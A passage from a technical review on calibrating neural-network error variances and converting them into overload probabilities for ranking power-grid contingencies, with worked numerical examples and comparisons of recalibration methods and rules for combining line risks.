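A fixed variance can match the average squared error exactly and still be wrong for every individual case. Suppose the errors on one output are Gaussian, with σ = 1 in half of the cases and σ = 3 in the other half. The mean squared residual is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the pooled σ is 2.24. The true probability of exceeding a limit 4 units above the prediction is about 0.00003 when σ = 1 and 0.091 when σ = 3. The pooled model gives 0.037 for both, which is over a thousand times too high when σ = 1 and less than half the true value when σ = 3.

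Prediction intervals have the same problem. The table compares this example with results from Jordahn and colleagues, who fitted one variance per prediction target on held-out data. Their 13 targets were ten molecular properties, the ages of people in photographs, house prices and song release years.

| Intended coverage | Cases with σ = 1 | Cases with σ = 3 | All cases in the example | Average over the 13 real targets |
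|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.6% | 66% | 83% | 86% |
| 95% | almost 100% | 86% | 93% | 91% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95% | 97% | 92.5% |

In both the example and the real data, the 80% intervals are too wide and the 99% intervals too narrow. Heavy-tailed errors with constant variance would produce the same pattern, so coverage alone doesn't show that the variance depends on the input. Better evidence would be a variance that changes with the input and predicts the errors on new data more accurately than a fixed one.

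### One scale factor

Some networks have an extra output that gives a variance for each case. An ensemble, which is a set of networks trained for the same task, provides one through the spread of its predictions. These variances are often too large or too small overall but still useful for ranking cases by likely error. Jordahn and colleagues found that networks whose variances had shrunk almost to zero often still gave larger variances to the cases with larger errors.

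The simplest correction multiplies every stated variance by the same number, α². If calibration case j has residual rⱼ and stated variance vⱼ, the Gaussian model then gives rⱼ/√vⱼ a variance of α². As with a fixed variance, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the mean square:

α² = mean(rⱼ²/vⱼ)

An α above 1 means the stated errors were too small. If every vⱼ equals 1, α² is the mean squared residual, so the fixed variance is a special case of this method. The sampling error of α² is also the same as for the fixed variance, about 10% with 200 independent Gaussian residuals. But a single case with a stated variance near zero can dominate the average, so the largest ratios are worth checking before trusting α.

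Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) introduced this kind of scaling for regression networks in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*. They took a network that draws boxes around objects in images and added a branch that predicts a σ for each of the box's four coordinates (horizontal position, vertical position, width and height). They trained the branch on one image collection, fitted one scaling factor for σ per coordinate on about 6,000 road scenes from another, and tested the result on about 1,500 further scenes containing 37,000 objects. The factors were between 1.1 and 1.2.

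To measure the improvement, they sorted the test cases into groups by predicted σ. For each group, they calculated the difference between the typical predicted and actual errors as a percentage of the predicted error, then averaged these percentages over the groups. This average, the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), fell from 13–25% to 5–8%.

Multiplying two stated σ values by the same factor doesn't change their ratio. The next table applies this scaling to the example, assuming unlimited calibration data. The correct values are σ = 1 and σ = 3.

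| Stated σ (quiet, erratic) | α | σ after scaling | Exceedance probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.00, 3.00 | 0.00003, 0.091 |
| 1, 2 | 1.27 | 1.27, 2.55 | 0.0009, 0.058 |
| 1, 1 | 2.24 | 2.24, 2.24 | 0.037, 0.037 |
| 1.5, 0.5 | 4.27 | 6.40, 2.13 | 0.27, 0.03 |

Scaling fully corrects the first row and partly corrects the second. In the last row, the stated variances are in the wrong order, and the scaled result is worse than a fixed variance.

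### A factor per output, or a variance per group

Outputs from the same network can need different scaling factors. In *A deep learning model for chemical shieldings in molecular organic solids*, Kellner, Holmes and colleagues (2025) trained eight networks to predict a magnetic property of atomic nuclei. They used 505 validation structures to fit one factor that scales the ensemble's spread for all chemical elements. The typical error was 0.43 parts per million for hydrogen and 10.4 for nitrogen. The ensemble can give these elements different variances, but a shared factor is right for both only if the ensemble's σ is off by the same ratio for each.

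In *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble*, Schäfer, Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested a case where a shared factor should have worked in theory. Their networks predict the energy of a group of atoms, and the force on each atom follows from the slope of the energy, so scaling the ensemble's spread in energy scales its spread in force by the same factor. They used the closed-form α² above, first with one factor fitted to the energies and then with a separate factor for the forces.

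Their score is useful here because it is 0% for a constant σ equal to the typical error on the test set. A negative score is therefore worse than a well-chosen fixed variance. A score of 100% would require knowing the size of every error in advance. These are the scores for forces, from ensembles trained to predict uncertainty in energy only:

| Material | Factor fitted to energies | Separate factor for forces |
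|---|---|---|
| Small peptide | 10% | 11% |
| Water | 9% | 16% |
| Barium titanate | −640% | 45% |
| Ionic liquid | −598% | −42% |
| Amorphous carbon | −34% | −9% |

For barium titanate, the separate factor for forces turned a useless error model into a good one. It didn't fix the error model for the ionic liquid, because the stated errors were far too small for boron and fluorine atoms but about right for the others, and no single factor can correct both. A factor for each element might, but Schäfer and colleagues instead retrained the ensemble to predict its uncertainty in the forces, which raised the score to 60%.

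Grouping also works when the network supplies no variance. For example, single and double line losses can each have their own variance. The groups must be identifiable before the simulator runs, and grouping does not correct for differences within a group.

Unlike a split by type of loss, grouping by season or total demand leaves fewer grid states for each variance estimate. If we split m independent residuals into two equal groups, estimating the second variance adds about 1/(2m) to the average Gaussian loss on new cases. Using one variance for both groups adds 0.255 when their σ values are 1 and 3, so even a small calibration set justifies the split. If the σ values differ by only 10%, using one variance adds 0.0023, and splitting lowers the expected loss only above about 220 independent residuals. The 75 grid states in the ranking study by Donnot and colleagues could therefore support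 a few coarse groups with clearly different errors, but no fine divisions.

### Isotonic regression on the predicted variance

Isotonic regression determines the groups from the data. It sorts the calibration cases by stated variance and fits a non-decreasing step function from stated variance to squared residual. Wherever the average squared residual would fall from one step to the next, the method merges the two steps and uses the average over all their cases.

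Isotonic regression can correct a ratio between σ values that a single scale factor leaves wrong. In the example, it recovers σ values of 1 and 3 from stated values of 1 and 2. If the stated values are in the reverse order, it merges all cases into one step and returns 2.24, the same as the fixed σ.

Something similar seems to have happened in experiments by Jordahn and colleagues. One of their comparison methods trains a variance output without letting it affect the features the network learns. For some molecular properties, this method's errors were larger where it predicted a smaller variance. The table compares its Gaussian loss on new molecules with the loss for a fixed variance (lower is better).

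| Molecular property | Fixed variance | Variance output, one scale factor | Variance output, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal energy at absolute zero | −2.85 | −2.32 | −2.85 |
| Enthalpy | −2.85 | −1.92 | −2.85 |
| Free energy | −2.74 | −1.48 | −2.75 |

After scaling, the variance output was worse than a fixed variance. Isotonic regression brought the loss back to almost exactly the fixed-variance level, as expected if it had merged nearly all the cases.

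The same flexibility makes isotonic regression prone to overfitting. Jordahn and colleagues had 2,410 calibration images for predicting age from photographs. Across four ways of training the variance output, the loss was between 3.32 and 3.60 with one scale factor but between 3.86 and 9.23 with isotonic regression. All four isotonic results were worse than the loss of 3.43 with a fixed variance.

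The lowest step is probably a weak point, because its height can't exceed the squared residual of the calibration case with the smallest stated variance. With Gaussian errors, that residual has an 8% chance of being less than a tenth of σ, which makes the lowest step less than a hundredth of the true variance. A new case that falls on this step with a typical error then adds at least 50 to the loss. Levi and colleagues preferred a single factor partly because it overfits less and partly because it sets no minimum or maximum σ.

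### Recalibrating the quantiles

Quantile recalibration, which Kuleshov and colleagues proposed in 2018, corrects the stated probabilities without changing the variance model. For each calibration case, we calculate u, the probability that the stated distribution assigns to values below the true one. If the distributions are calibrated, u is below 0.05 in 5% of cases, below 0.5 in 50%, and so on. If u is below 0.05 in 9% of cases instead, the method replaces a stated probability of 0.05 with 0.09, and it makes the same kind of correction at every other level. Isotonic regression can be used to fit this replacement rule, which is separate from using it to fit the variances.

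The method can correct the shape of a distribution, including tails that are too thin, but it can't separate cases that the model treats alike. Applied to a fixed Gaussian, it replaces the bell curve with the observed distribution of the residuals. In the two-group example, every case with a limit 4 units away would get an exceedance probability of 0.046, the average of the two groups' true probabilities, 0.00003 and 0.091. This corrects the average, but the probability is still wrong for each group.

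Levi and colleagues showed that predictions can be calibrated in this sense even when the stated σ is unrelated to the errors. They simulated data in which the true σ varied between 0.1 and 1, and gave each case a stated σ drawn at random. After quantile recalibration on 6,000 cases, the stated quantiles matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly, but the ENCE was 49%, compared with 2% when a network learned σ from the data.

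The method improves the frequencies on real data. On 57 datasets, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) compared corrections applied after training with penalties for miscalibration during training, setting aside 15% of each dataset for the corrections. The corrections gave significantly better calibration than the penalties. Dheur and Ben Taieb attribute this to a link with conformal prediction, a way of setting intervals with guaranteed average coverage.

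The improvement could come with an increase in the loss based on probability density (the Gaussian loss is one version). A replacement rule made of straight segments increased this loss significantly, while a smooth rule did not increase it much. The density depends on the slope of the rule, and the slope of each segment depends on the gap between two neighbouring values of u, which is mostly due to chance.

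In *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression* (2024), Dheur and Ben Taieb later built the smooth rule into training and then recalibrated again on separate data. This gave a lower loss than ordinary training on most of the same 57 datasets, even though the ordinary networks could also train on the calibration cases. Each training step took almost twice as long.

### A variance model on the network's internal features

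The most flexible option here fits a new variance model after training. Jordahn and colleagues freeze the network and take the numbers its layers compute for each held-out case. For each layer, they predict the variance from a weighted sum of these numbers, passed through a function that keeps the result positive, and choose the weights that minimise the Gaussian loss on the held-out residuals. They then average the resulting Gaussians, which all have the network's prediction as their mean, so the point predictions don't change.

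This gave a lower loss than a fixed variance on all 13 targets. For internal energy at absolute zero, the loss fell from −2.85 to −3.46, so the true values typically received about 1.8 times as much probability density. On 10 of the 13 targets, it also did better than every variance output that was trained with the network and rescaled afterwards. The exceptions were one molecular property, house prices and song years.

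The method needed only 200 held-out molecules to beat the rescaled variance outputs on one molecular target. This robustness came from averaging over the layers, since many of the single variance models were highly sensitive to the amount of held-out data. A more complex model did worse on the internal energy target. A small neural network fitted to all the layers together had a loss between −1.72 and 6.32, depending on the strength of a penalty on its weights, while a weighted sum of the same features stayed between −3.25 and −2.51.

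A variance model can use only the information that the network retains. If one input determines the mean and another determines only the spread, a network trained to predict the mean may discard the second input. Schäfer and colleagues seem to have met this problem with the ionic liquid. Their network gave some unusual low-density structures nearly the same internal features as ordinary ones, and a method that derives the variance from the last layer predicted small errors for them. The method's score for energies was −78%. Retraining only the last layer lowered the score to −138%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 66%.

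One could add such a variance model to the grid network of Donnot and colleagues without retraining the network, but the 75 calibration states would provide only 75 examples of how errors differ between grid states. The experiments on molecules and photographs don't show whether 75 examples would be enough.

### Choosing a measure of improvement

Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods, including variance scaling and quantile recalibration, to ensembles trained on 16 real datasets. They compared a range of quality measures before and after recalibration, ignoring changes below 3%. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another got worse, so the same recalibration could be reported as a success or a failure depending on the measure chosen.

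They recommend ENCE as a practical choice, because it was among the most reliable measures when they deliberately distorted predictions that had been calibrated. For deciding whether a fixed variance is enough, however, ENCE has a serious blind spot. It groups cases by their stated σ, and a fixed variance gives every case the same one. The two-group example shows the effect, again with unlimited data:

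| Error model | ENCE | Gaussian loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.9 for quiet cases, 3.3 for erratic cases | 10% | 0.010 |
| σ = 2.24 for all cases | 0% | 0.255 |

Replacing the first model with the second makes ENCE perfect but discards almost all of the model's information about individual cases. Levi and colleagues anticipated this and recommend also reporting how much the stated σ values vary. However, random σ values vary too, so the variation may not be informative.

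The Gaussian loss distinguishes these two models, but it changes little when the overall scale of σ is slightly wrong. When Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every correct σ by 0.9, the Gaussian loss and similar scores generally changed by less than their 3% threshold. In theory, this error raises the Gaussian loss by only 0.012 per case. Yet it lowers the predicted probability of exceeding a limit three true σ above the prediction from 0.00135 to 0.00043, about a third of the correct value. The percentage change in the loss also depends on the output's units, because switching from amperes to kiloamperes adds a constant to the loss.

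For a grid, it would make sense to compare the Gaussian loss with a fixed σ to the loss with a variable σ on the same test states. The mean squared residual could then be checked against the stated variance separately for groups that matter to operators, such as double losses or hours of high demand. Wibbeke and colleagues found that calibration measures became consistent only with about 500 to 1,000 test cases. The 25 test states in the ranking study may not provide that many independent cases.

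## How does an error variance become a probability of exceeding a limit?

Whether σ is fixed or varies from case to case, the step from σ to a probability is the same. The true value of output i is the prediction plus the residual, so it exceeds the limit cᵢ exactly when the residual is larger than cᵢ − ŷᵢ. Under the Gaussian error model, the residual divided by σᵢ has mean 0 and variance 1, which gives

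P(yᵢ > cᵢ) = 1 − Φ((cᵢ − ŷᵢ)/σᵢ)

The fraction in this formula is the standardised margin z, the distance from the prediction up to the limit in units of σ. If the network predicts 95 A on a line with a limit of 100 A and σ is 4 A, then z = 1.25 and the exceedance probability is 10.6%. Donnot and colleagues use this formula to score each line.

The formula assumes that residuals follow N(0, σᵢ²) among cases with similar predictions, not just over the whole calibration set. If the network tends to predict too low on heavily loaded lines and too high on others, the mean residual could still be zero, but the probabilities near the limit would be too small.

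Power can flow along a line in either direction, so *Gaussian Processes in Power Systems* (Tan, Su and colleagues, 2025) defines the risk as the probability that the absolute value of the flow exceeds the limit. In the example, this adds the probability of a flow below −100 A, which is negligible because −100 A is almost 49 typical errors away.

They also define severity as the average excess over the limit in the cases that exceed it. A line with a gap of 50 A and a σ of 40 A has the same 10.6% exceedance probability as the line in the example, but when it exceeds the limit, the average excess is about 19 A, compared with 1.9 A in the example.

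### A larger σ moves the probability towards 50%

The effect of σ depends on whether the prediction is above or below the limit. The table gives exceedance probabilities for a limit of 100 A.

| σ | Prediction 95 A | Prediction 100 A | Prediction 105 A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 A | 0.6% | 50% | 99.4% |
| 4 A | 10.6% | 50% | 89.4% |
| 8 A | 26.6% | 50% | 73.4% |

As σ shrinks towards zero, the first column approaches 0% and the last approaches 100%, which is the same as treating the prediction as exact. A σ that is too small therefore understates the probability of exceeding the limit when the prediction is below the limit and overstates it when the prediction is above.

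On a power grid, underestimating danger is the more serious error. It is also the more common one, because most contingencies are harmless and so most predictions lie below their limits.

Changing σ never moves the probability of exceeding the limit across 50%, so an operator who only wants to know whether an overload is more likely than not can ignore σ and compare the prediction with the limit. σ matters because operators also care about much smaller probabilities, which are the most sensitive to it. The next table shows how the probabilities change if the true σ is 10% larger than the estimate.

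| Standardised margin, from the estimated σ | Estimated probability | Probability with the true σ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.2% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.014% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 9.6 |

The ratio grows quickly because the logarithm of a Gaussian tail probability falls roughly as the square of the margin. For a margin z of 2 or more, raising σ by 1% raises the probability by about (z² + 1)%, or about 5% at a margin of 2 and 17% at a margin of 4.

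Sampling error alone can produce differences of this size. With 75 independent Gaussian residuals, σ̂ has a standard error of about 8%. If the true σ is 8% below or above the estimate, the true probability at an estimated margin of 2 is 1.5% or 3.2%. At an estimated margin of 4, it is 0.0007% or 0.011%, a 15-fold range. A calculated probability of 0.003% therefore shows little more than that the true probability is very small, even if the errors are Gaussian that far from the mean.

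### Three ways to combine the lines

A contingency is dangerous if even one line overloads. Reliability engineers call this a series system. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) describes both series systems and parallel systems, which fail only if every component fails. The operator needs the probability that at least one line overloads, which can't be calculated from the separate line probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on alone.

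Suppose that in one contingency, ten lines each have a 5% probability of exceeding their limits, and in another, a single line has a 20% probability. All other lines are safe in both cases.

| Rule | Formula | Ten lines at 5% | One line at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | largest pᵢ | 5% | 20% |
| Independence | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… | 40% | 20% |
| Union bound | p₁ + p₂ + …, at most 100% | 50% | 20% |

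The single line is four times as dangerous as the ten lines when judged by the maximum, but the ten lines are at least twice as dangerous when judged by either of the other rules.

The maximum is a lower bound, because an overload on the line most likely to be overloaded is enough to make the contingency dangerous. The sum is an upper bound, because it counts a case twice if two lines are overloaded together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the equivalent result for systems whose components must all work, and shows that both bounds can be reached. For the ten lines, the true probability is 5% if all are overloaded in the same cases, and 50% if no two are overloaded together. Narrowing this range requires information about how the errors depend on each other.

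Donnot and colleagues use the maximum of the line probabilities in both 2018 grid papers, without giving a reason. The maximum would be exact if the line outcomes were known, because with 1 for an overload and 0 for none, the outcome for the whole grid is the largest line outcome. But the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages, so using probabilities in place of outcomes gives a result that is too low unless the line most likely to overload is overloaded whenever any other line is. The bias correction in their risk-assessment paper can't fix the order of the two contingencies, because it subtracts the same amount from both scores.

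The maximum does have an advantage when small probabilities are unreliable. After a single loss on the 186-line grid, 185 lines remain in service. If each had a calculated probability of 0.1%, the maximum would be 0.1%, but assuming independence would give 17% and the union bound would give 18.5%. The last two results would be false alarms if the small probabilities came from a σ that was too large, but if those probabilities were correct and the errors were nearly independent, the maximum would understate a serious risk.

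Engineers also use the union bound in reverse, to divide an acceptable total risk among many limits. *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) does this for reservoirs, giving each upper and lower volume limit an equal share of the risk. For 185 power lines and a total risk of 5%, each line's share would be 0.027%, which requires a standardised margin of 3.46, compared with 1.64 for a single line carrying the full 5%.

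This method bounds the total risk however the errors are correlated, but only if each σ is right. If every σ were 10% too small, the true probability per line would be about three times its share, and the bound on the total would rise from 5% to about 15%.

### Correlated errors decide which rule is closest

Suppose that the errors on the ten lines are jointly Gaussian and that every pair has the same correlation. Each line still has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, but the probability of at least one overload falls as the correlation rises:

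| Correlation between errors | Probability of at least one overload |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 1 | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the maximum is too low by a factor of five and the independence formula is too high by a factor of 1.6. At 0.9, the maximum is closer. The ten-line contingency is more dangerous than the single line at 20% only when the correlation is below about 0.65.

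In *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy*, Brock, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the union bound highly conservative because it ignores correlation. They argue that when constraints are highly correlated, satisfying all of them should cost only slightly more than satisfying one. For the ten lines, the 50% bound is four times the actual probability when the errors have a correlation of 0.9, but not far above the 40% probability when they are independent.

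Errors on a grid could be correlated in either direction. If the network underestimates the total power entering a region, it will probably predict too little on several of the lines that lead there, so their errors are positively correlated. If it gets the total right but divides it wrongly between two parallel lines, one prediction will be too low and the other too high, so their errors are negatively correlated. Negative correlation raises the probability of at least one overload above the value for independent errors, towards the sum of the individual probabilities. These two values are close when the individual probabilities are small. For two lines that each have a 5% probability of overload, independence gives 9.75% and the sum is 10%.

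Positive correlation makes it less likely that any line is overloaded, but more likely that several are overloaded at once. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps of an automated process, each with a 5% chance of failing. The measured correlation lowered the probability of at least one failure from 9.75% to 8.3%, but raised the probability of both failing from 0.25% to 1.7%. On a grid, two overloads at once may well be worse than one, but a score that only records whether any line is overloaded doesn't distinguish between them.

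The same paper shows that positive correlation between every pair of events does not always lower the probability that at least one occurs. In its counterexample, that probability is 0.96, compared with 0.875 under independence. This can't happen if the errors are jointly Gaussian and no correlation is negative, because the probability is then at most its value under independence (Slepian's inequality).

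### Joint models of all the lines

The relevant correlations are those between the residuals. The currents on two lines may rise and fall together because both follow demand, but if the network predicts that common movement correctly, it doesn't make the errors correlated. Zhou and Vanschoren (2026), in *Residual Correlation as a Diagnostic for Joint-Uncertainty Gains from GP Coregionalisation*, measured how much a joint model improved the Gaussian loss for all outputs together on 16 datasets with 2 to 16 outputs each. Joint modelling barely changed the point predictions. The improvement in loss had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a measure of residual correlation, but only 0.07 with the average correlation between the outputs.

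Their own method suits a network that already has a σ for each output. It keeps the predictions and variances and adds only the correlations. Applied to the grid, it would work as follows:

1. Divide every calibration residual by the σ of its line.
2. Calculate the correlation Rᵢⱼ between these standardised residuals for each pair of lines.
3. Set the covariance of the errors on lines i and j to Rᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ.
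4. Draw, say, 10,000 sets of errors for the whole grid from the Gaussian distribution with these covariances.
5. Add each set to the predicted flows for a contingency, and count the share of sets in which at least one line still in service exceeds its limit.

If the true share is 5%, 10,000 draws estimate it with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. With fixed variances, the same draws can be reused for every contingency, so little extra computation is needed. The exceedance probability of each line does not change, apart from sampling error.

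The correlations are harder to estimate than the variances. A grid of 186 lines has 17,205 pairs of lines. If each of the 75 calibration states counts as one independent observation, an estimated correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.12.

A single correlation matrix may also average out correlations that differ between inputs. In an artificial test by Zhou and Vanschoren, the correlation changed sign between regions of the input space. One matrix for all cases improved the loss by only 0.08, while a separate matrix for each region improved it by 1.18. Something similar could happen on a power grid, since a line outage changes how power divides among the remaining lines.

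A network can instead output a different covariance matrix for every case. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a network that outputs a triangular matrix L and uses LLᵀ, which is always a valid covariance matrix. For k outputs, L has k(k + 1)/2 entries to estimate, or 17,391 for the 186 lines. According to the paper, estimating so many entries takes a lot of computation and is prone to overfitting.

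A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. After training, it gives both a mean and a variance for each new input, so it needs no separate error model. It does not necessarily model several outputs jointly. *Learning Power Flow with Confidence* (2023), for example, models the voltage at each node with its own function.

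A vector-valued, or multi-output, Gaussian process also models the covariance between outputs. In one common version, which *Consensus-based Recursive Multi-Output Gaussian Process* (2026) describes, each output is a weighted sum of a few shared random functions. Two outputs that put large weights on the same function are strongly correlated. However, the computation required grows with the cube of the number of outputs, according to Tan, Su and colleagues. Without approximations, going from one line to 186 would multiply it by about 6.4 million.

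*Scalable Risk Assessment of Rare Events in Power Systems* (Tan, Zhao and Chen, 2025) made the approach practical for grids of up to 1,354 nodes by combining a vector-valued Gaussian process with a neural network. This surrogate evaluates the cases in which few components are lost, which make up more than 90% of the total, and the simulator evaluates the rest. A separate classifier selects rare, worrying cases for resampling to counteract bias in the surrogate. The paper reports the same accuracy as repeated simulation with much less computation. However, the review by Tan, Su and colleagues describes this model as focused on voltage instability and failed power-flow calculations, and cites different work on Gaussian processes for overload risk. The model's success is therefore only indirect evidence about line limits.

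Another option is to run random simulations of the whole grid, so that each sample includes the dependence between lines. *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (2026) samples how the grid evolves after a fault, adds up the time each monitored line spends above its limit, and ranks faults by the probability that this total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is the probability that at least one line is overloaded for some time. A higher threshold gives more weight to long or simultaneous overloads.

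The calibration set of Donnot and colleagues is enough to choose among the maximum, independence and the union bound without a joint model. It contains the true flows after every contingency, so it shows whether any line exceeded its limit. One could group the contingencies by the score each rule gives them and count the dangerous ones in each group. If about 40% of the contingencies resembling the ten-line example were dangerous, the independence formula would be close enough, whatever the individual correlations.

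## When does miscalibration change which cases rank as riskiest?

An operator with a fixed number of simulator runs needs the contingencies in the right order more than exact probabilities, and many errors in σ leave that order unchanged. Take two cases on the same line, with the same limit c and the same σ, where case a has the higher prediction:

(c − ŷₐ)/σ < (c − ŷ_b)/σ, because ŷₐ > ŷ_b and σ is positive

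1 − Φ((c − ŷₐ)/σ) > 1 − Φ((c − ŷ_b)/σ), because Φ is strictly increasing

So case a has the higher exceedance probability for every positive σ. With a limit of 100 A, a prediction of 95 A outranks one of 90 A whether σ is 1 A or 50 A. Both probabilities are below one in a million when σ is 1 A, and they are 46% and 42% when σ is 50 A. The ranking also doesn't depend on the Gaussian shape, because the second line holds for any strictly increasing function in place of Φ.

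The same is true of corrections to the probabilities themselves. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), a paper on the stated confidence of language models, points out that a strictly increasing correction changes the values but leaves every ranking-based measure the same. According to *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), a correction that is flat in places, as isotonic regression often is, preserves the order except where it creates ties. Rounding can also create ties. In double precision, 1 − Φ(z) rounds to exactly zero once z passes about 8.3, so a σ that is much too small gives many cases the same score. Sorting by the standardised margin avoids these ties.

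The result extends to whole contingencies under the maximum rule of Donnot and colleagues. The line with the highest exceedance probability is the one with the smallest standardised margin. If every σ on the grid is wrong by the same factor, all the standardised margins are scaled equally, and the ranking of the contingencies does not change.

This fails for rules that add up the risk over lines. In the earlier example, the union bound gave 50% to a contingency with ten lines at 5% and 20% to one with a single line at 20%. If every σ were half as large, the bounds would be 0.5% and 4.6%, and the contingency with the single line would rank first. Shrinking every σ by about a quarter is enough to reverse the ranking.

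### Lines with different errors

The ratio between the σ values of two lines does affect the ranking. Suppose that two lines both have a limit of 100 A:

| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 95 A | 90 A |
| Typical error σ | 2 A | 10 A |
| Distance to the limit | 5 A | 10 A |
| Standardised margin | 2.5 | 1 |
| Exceedance probability with a shared σ of 7.2 A | 24% | 8% |
| Exceedance probability with each line's own σ | 0.6% | 16% |

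Line A ranks as riskier by raw margin, and also under any σ shared by both lines. The shared σ of 7.2 A in the table comes from pooling the two lines' squared errors equally. When each line has its own σ, line B is about 25 times as likely as line A to exceed its limit.

Line B ranks first whenever σ_B/σ_A is greater than the ratio of the raw margins, which is 2. The true ratio of the σ values is 5, so the estimated ratio would have to be too low by a factor of 2.5 to reverse the order. Sampling error is unlikely to be that large. With 75 independent Gaussian residuals per line, each σ̂ is uncertain by about 8%, and the ratio by about 12% if the two estimates are independent. Sampling error therefore mainly reorders lines whose standardised margins were already close.

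Under the maximum rule, every contingency with at least one predicted overload ranks above every contingency without one, because changing σ cannot move an exceedance probability across 50%. If the operator can check all the predicted overloads, σ affects only which of the remaining cases to check next.

Giving each line its own σ amounts to rescaling each group's scores separately. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) studies this for groups of people. Applying an increasing function to one group's risk scores preserves the order within the group but changes how its members rank against everyone else. The paper measures ranking quality with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Adjusting one group's scores on four datasets changed the overall AUC by between 0.001 and 0.019, so the effect on a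 pooled ranking can be small.

The effect can also be large enough to reverse a comparison between methods. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examined 239 pairs of scores in which one score ranked cases better than the other within every task. In 66 of the pairs, that score ranked cases worse than the other on some mixture of the tasks. Rescaling the scores separately within each task removed all 66 reversals without changing the order within any task.

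### One line with a varying σ

The order can also be wrong on a single line if σ differs between cases. In the earlier example, the line had a typical error of 2 A after single losses and 4 A after double losses, and pooling gave a σ of 3.98 A. If the limit is 100 A and the network predicts 95 A after a single loss and 92 A after a double loss, the pooled σ gives probabilities of exceeding the limit of 10.5% and 2.2%, so the single loss ranks first. The correct probabilities are 0.6% and 2.3%, which put the double loss first.

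Applying an increasing function to the final probabilities cannot repair this, because it keeps the two cases in the wrong order. It can only make the stated values right on average. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* separates the two kinds of error with a small example. A model states 90% confidence in every answer, but it is always right on one family of questions, which is 80% of the total, and always wrong on the other. The mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is 0.17. Changing every 90% to 80% calibrates the model but lowers this error only to 0.16, and removing the rest requires telling the two families apart.

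In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) call this remainder the grouping loss, because it comes from giving the same probability to cases with different risks. On the grid, a separate σ for double losses reduces it, as does a σ that depends on the input in the right way.

### Scores multiplied by event probabilities

A contingency that rarely happens adds little to the total risk, even if it is certain to cause an overload. In their risk-assessment paper, Donnot and colleagues therefore rank contingencies by multiplying each one's overload score by its probability. The absolute level of the score matters in this ranking, so even an error shared by every line can change the order.

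They assume that a given single loss is 186 times as likely as a given double loss (5.4 × 10⁻³ against 2.9 × 10⁻⁵). A double loss that is certain to cause an overload therefore gets a weighted score of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. A single loss scores higher if its stated overload probability exceeds 1/186, or 0.54%, so a harmless single loss with a stated probability of 0.6% ranks above every double loss on the grid.

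A score of 0.54% corresponds to a standardised margin of 2.55, so a case reaches that score if one line is within 2.55σ of its limit. If the pooled σ is twice the typical error after single losses, as in the example above, a line within about 5.1 true σ of its limit is enough. The actual probability of an overload at that distance is about one in five million.

This happened when Donnot and colleagues tried the weighting in their ranking work. All the single losses ranked first, which they attribute partly to non-Gaussian flow errors. They then replaced the ratio of the probabilities with its logarithm, about 5.2, which can't be interpreted as a risk but gave better rankings.

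Their explanation gives the ratio of the two probabilities as 1,000, not 186. The difference may come from how they scaled the French failure rates to the smaller test grid. From records for 1994 to 2015, they estimated hourly rates of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for a given line and 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ for a given pair. For about 10,000 lines, these rates add up to 0.012 for single losses and 0.0011 for double losses, a ratio of 11. The risk-assessment paper gives the totals as 0.12 and 0.06, and uses their ratio of 2 to set the probabilities for the test grid. Matching a ratio of 11 would make single losses about 1,000 times as likely as double ones.

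On the French grid itself, the hourly rates of single and double losses differ by a factor of about 55,000. A single loss would therefore outrank a double loss that is certain to cause an overload if the single loss's score were above 0.0018%, which corresponds to a standardised margin of 4.1. Very few calibration sets are large enough to check probabilities that small.

The bias correction in the risk-assessment paper can also change the ranking, because it comes before the weighting. Suppose a single loss scores 1% and a double loss scores 100%. Their weighted scores are 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so the single loss ranks first. If the correction subtracts 0.6 percentage points from both unweighted scores, the single loss's weighted score falls to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ while the double loss's hardly changes, so the double loss ranks first.

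Miscalibration can also change which cases rank as riskiest by expected cost. Suppose one overload has a true probability of 2.3% and a cost of 10, and another has a true probability of 16% and a cost of 1. Their expected costs are 0.23 and 0.16, so the first is riskier. If both σ values are 20% too small, the stated probabilities fall to 0.6% and 10.6%, the expected costs become 0.06 and 0.11, and the second overload is wrongly ranked first.

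### The price of a wrong ranking

Imagine 1,000 equally likely contingencies that each threaten only line A from the table above, and another 1,000 that each threaten only line B. The operator has time for 1,000 simulator runs.

| Error model | Cases checked | Overloads found | Overloads missed | Estimate of overloads missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions taken as exact, ranked by raw margin | Line A | 6 | 159 | 0 |
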